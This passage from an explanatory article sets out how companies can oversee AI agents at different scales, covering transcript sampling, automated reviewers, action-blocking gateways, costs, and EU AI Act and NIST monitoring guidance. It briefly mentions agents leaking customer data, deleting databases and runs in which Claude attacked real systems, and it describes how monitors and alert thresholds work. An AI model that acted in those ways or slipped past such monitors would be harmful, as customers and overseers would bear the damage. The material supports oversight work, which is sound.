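Matthew Arthurs, who promotes his own framework for managing AI decisions, criticises reviewing a fixed percentage of decisions in *Why Human Audits of AI Decisions Fail* (Insurance Thought Leadership). In his example, an insurer goes from 1,000 decisions a week to 5,000 while its review team stays the same size, so the team checks a smaller share of them. This hardly affects how accurately the insurer can estimate its error rate, but the same error rate now harms five times as many people.

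Arthurs recommends that companies first sort decisions into those AI may make alone, those that need a person's approval and those only people should make. They would then set a basic level of review and increase it after certain events, such as a new model, a rise in complaints or an expansion into a new product. The retailer could, for example, double its sample for two weeks after every change of model.

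### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act sets requirements for high-risk AI systems. These include systems used for purposes listed in Annex III, such as remote biometric identification and screening job applicants, and AI in certain regulated products. An agent that handles refunds and deliveries is probably not high-risk, but one that decides which customers can buy on credit might be.

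The duties don't apply yet. In July 2026, the European Union postponed them until 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and 2 August 2028 for the regulated products. It left the wording of the main articles on logs and oversight unchanged. The European Commission publishes three of them online as *Article 12*, *Article 14* and *Article 26*, and the website artificialintelligenceact.eu reproduces Article 19. In the Act, a provider is the company that develops a system, or has it developed, and sells it or puts it into service under its own name. A deployer is an organisation that uses a system.

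| Article | Who must comply | Main duty |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | Provider | Build the system so that it can record events automatically throughout its lifetime |
| 14 | Provider | Design the system so that people can oversee it while it is in use, notice anomalies, override its output and stop it |
| 19 | Provider | Keep the logs under its control for at least six months |
| 26 | Deployer | Appoint overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority; monitor the system; keep the logs under its control for at least six months |

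None of these articles sets a number of transcripts to read or a general rule for whether people or software should read them. Oversight must match the system's risks, its autonomy and the setting where it is used. A morning review alone would probably not be enough, because Article 14 requires that people can oversee and interrupt the system during use. It also requires that overseers can stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output.

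The six-month rule covers only logs under the company's control, so it doesn't apply to a chain of thought that a deployer never receives. Data-protection law may set a different period. A company that handles payment cards must also keep its audit logs for at least 12 months under card industry rules.

If deployers have reason to think a system presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights even when used as instructed, they must suspend it and inform the provider and the authorities without undue delay. They must report serious incidents immediately. A company that reads its logs once a week could struggle to do this in time.

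The duties apply to a system already in use before they begin only if its design later changes significantly, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. The European Commission has until 2 August 2027 to specify where it will relax some duties for products that other EU laws already regulate just as strictly.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has published a study of the problem but no binding rule. The study, *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), draws on three workshops and 87 papers. It lists "scaling human-driven monitoring alongside rapid rollouts" as a barrier and cites a warning that people may not keep up with the speed and complexity of live monitoring. It leaves open how often to monitor and how to balance automated and human checks.

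Workshop participants also described a lack of standards and said it was often unclear what to do after a monitor found an anomaly. Rao and colleagues report these views without testing them. With no official figure to cite, a company should write down its own reasons for its sample size.

### Deciding which actions to block

Before a company chooses how many transcripts to read, it should list what its agent can do and mark the irreversible actions. An agent that can delete the customer database needs blocking from its first run, even if it runs only thirty times a day. Blocking may be unnecessary for an agent that summarises a million meetings a day.

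Some actions can be made reversible, which often takes less work than checking them. The retailer could hold refunds for an hour before paying them and keep deleted files for 30 days. It can't recall an email, so it should check risky emails before the agent sends them.

Suppose a gateway holds any email with personal details if the agent changed the contact address earlier in the same run. If it holds ten emails a day and an employee spends ten minutes phoning each customer, the checks cost $100 a day. If the agent would otherwise leak an address this way once every two days, the retailer pays $200 to prevent each leak, compared with about $2,500 for the automated reviewer to find one after it has happened.

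A rule like this is affordable only because it holds very few emails.

### Thirty runs a day

When an agent produces 30 transcripts a day, people should read all of them. At ten minutes each, this takes five hours and costs $300 a day, and two readers can finish in a morning. They will see every kind of task the agent handles and can base their categories on all the transcripts. If they find no problems in ten days, the 300 transcripts suggest an error rate below 1%, though that limit is somewhat higher if the readers miss some problems.

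An automated reviewer would cost about $3 a day to run, but the engineering would cost far more. The company should start with a few fixed rules and a spending limit. If it expects use of the agent to grow, it can also run an automated reviewer in the background and compare its verdicts with the readers'. A month would produce 900 labelled transcripts. With an error rate of 1%, only about nine would contain a problem, which is too few to measure recall but enough to reveal a badly written prompt.

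Long runs are an exception because nobody could review 30 of them in a morning. The runs in which Claude attacked real systems each involved at least ten hours of active work. For runs this long, software should first list every outward action and every connection to another system. People can then check the lists for all 30 runs and read the transcript around anything that looks wrong.

Reading all the logs the next day can't stop an action before it happens. If the agent can move money or delete records, a person should approve each of those actions before it runs, which is easy at this volume.

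### Five thousand runs a day

The retailer needs both methods. Fixed rules should check every run, and the gateway should hold the few actions that are both risky and hard to undo. An automated reviewer should read all 5,000 transcripts in two stages. People should check up to 40 alerts a day and read the daily sample of 50 transcripts, 30 of them drawn at random from all runs.

| Part of the system | Daily cost |
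|---|---|
| Two-stage automated review | $240 |
| Engineering | $90 |
| 40 alerts | $400 |
| 50 sampled transcripts, ten of them read twice | $600 |
| Ten held emails | $100 |
| Total | $1,430 |

This comes to about 29 cents per run. The automated reviewer might flag 95 runs a day, more than twice what staff can check, so the retailer would have to combine related alerts or have a second model filter them.

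A retailer with only $500 a day, excluding engineering costs, should pay for the held emails first and then for the 30 random readings, which together cost $400. It could use the rest to run the automated reviewer on the 500 riskiest runs, for about $55, and check the four most serious alerts. It would lose most of its coverage of ordinary runs but still prevent the worst harm it knows about and have some chance of discovering new problems.

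### Millions of runs a day

At five million runs a day, a false-alarm rate of 1% would produce about 50,000 false alerts daily and require more than a thousand full-time readers. A rate of 0.01% would produce about 500, which ten people could handle. OpenAI's monitor for its coding agents had an even lower alert rate, but OpenAI couldn't measure how many problems it missed.

Reviewing every run at 10 cents each would cost $500,000 a day, so review has to be done in stages. Two stages would cut the cost to about $217,000 a day. A developer that runs its own model can cut it much further with probes, as Anthropic did. Software should also investigate flagged cases and check them against outside records before alerting anyone.

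The human sample doesn't have to grow a thousandfold. Readers who notice 70% of problems need to read 427 transcripts to have a 95% chance of finding a fault that affects 1% of a product's runs. A company with ten products could read that many from each product every week. This would average 610 transcripts a day in total and cost $6,100 a day, less than 3% of the cost of the two-stage review. The company should draw separate samples for each new version of the model.

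Rare faults matter more at this scale because they affect so many people. A fault in one run out of 10,000 would harm 500 customers a day, yet the weekly sample would have only about a one in four chance of revealing it. Complaints become a better way to find such faults, since some of the 500 people affected are likely to write in. The company should group complaints automatically and match each one to a run.

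A fault in 1% of runs would affect about 35 people a minute, so it would already have affected more than 500 by the time a team responded 15 minutes later. Software should automatically pause the affected tool when a reliable rule detects serious harm, and people should decide when to restart it. The company can also limit the damage by giving each new model only 1% of the traffic for its first few days. The same fault would then affect 500 people a day instead of 50,000.
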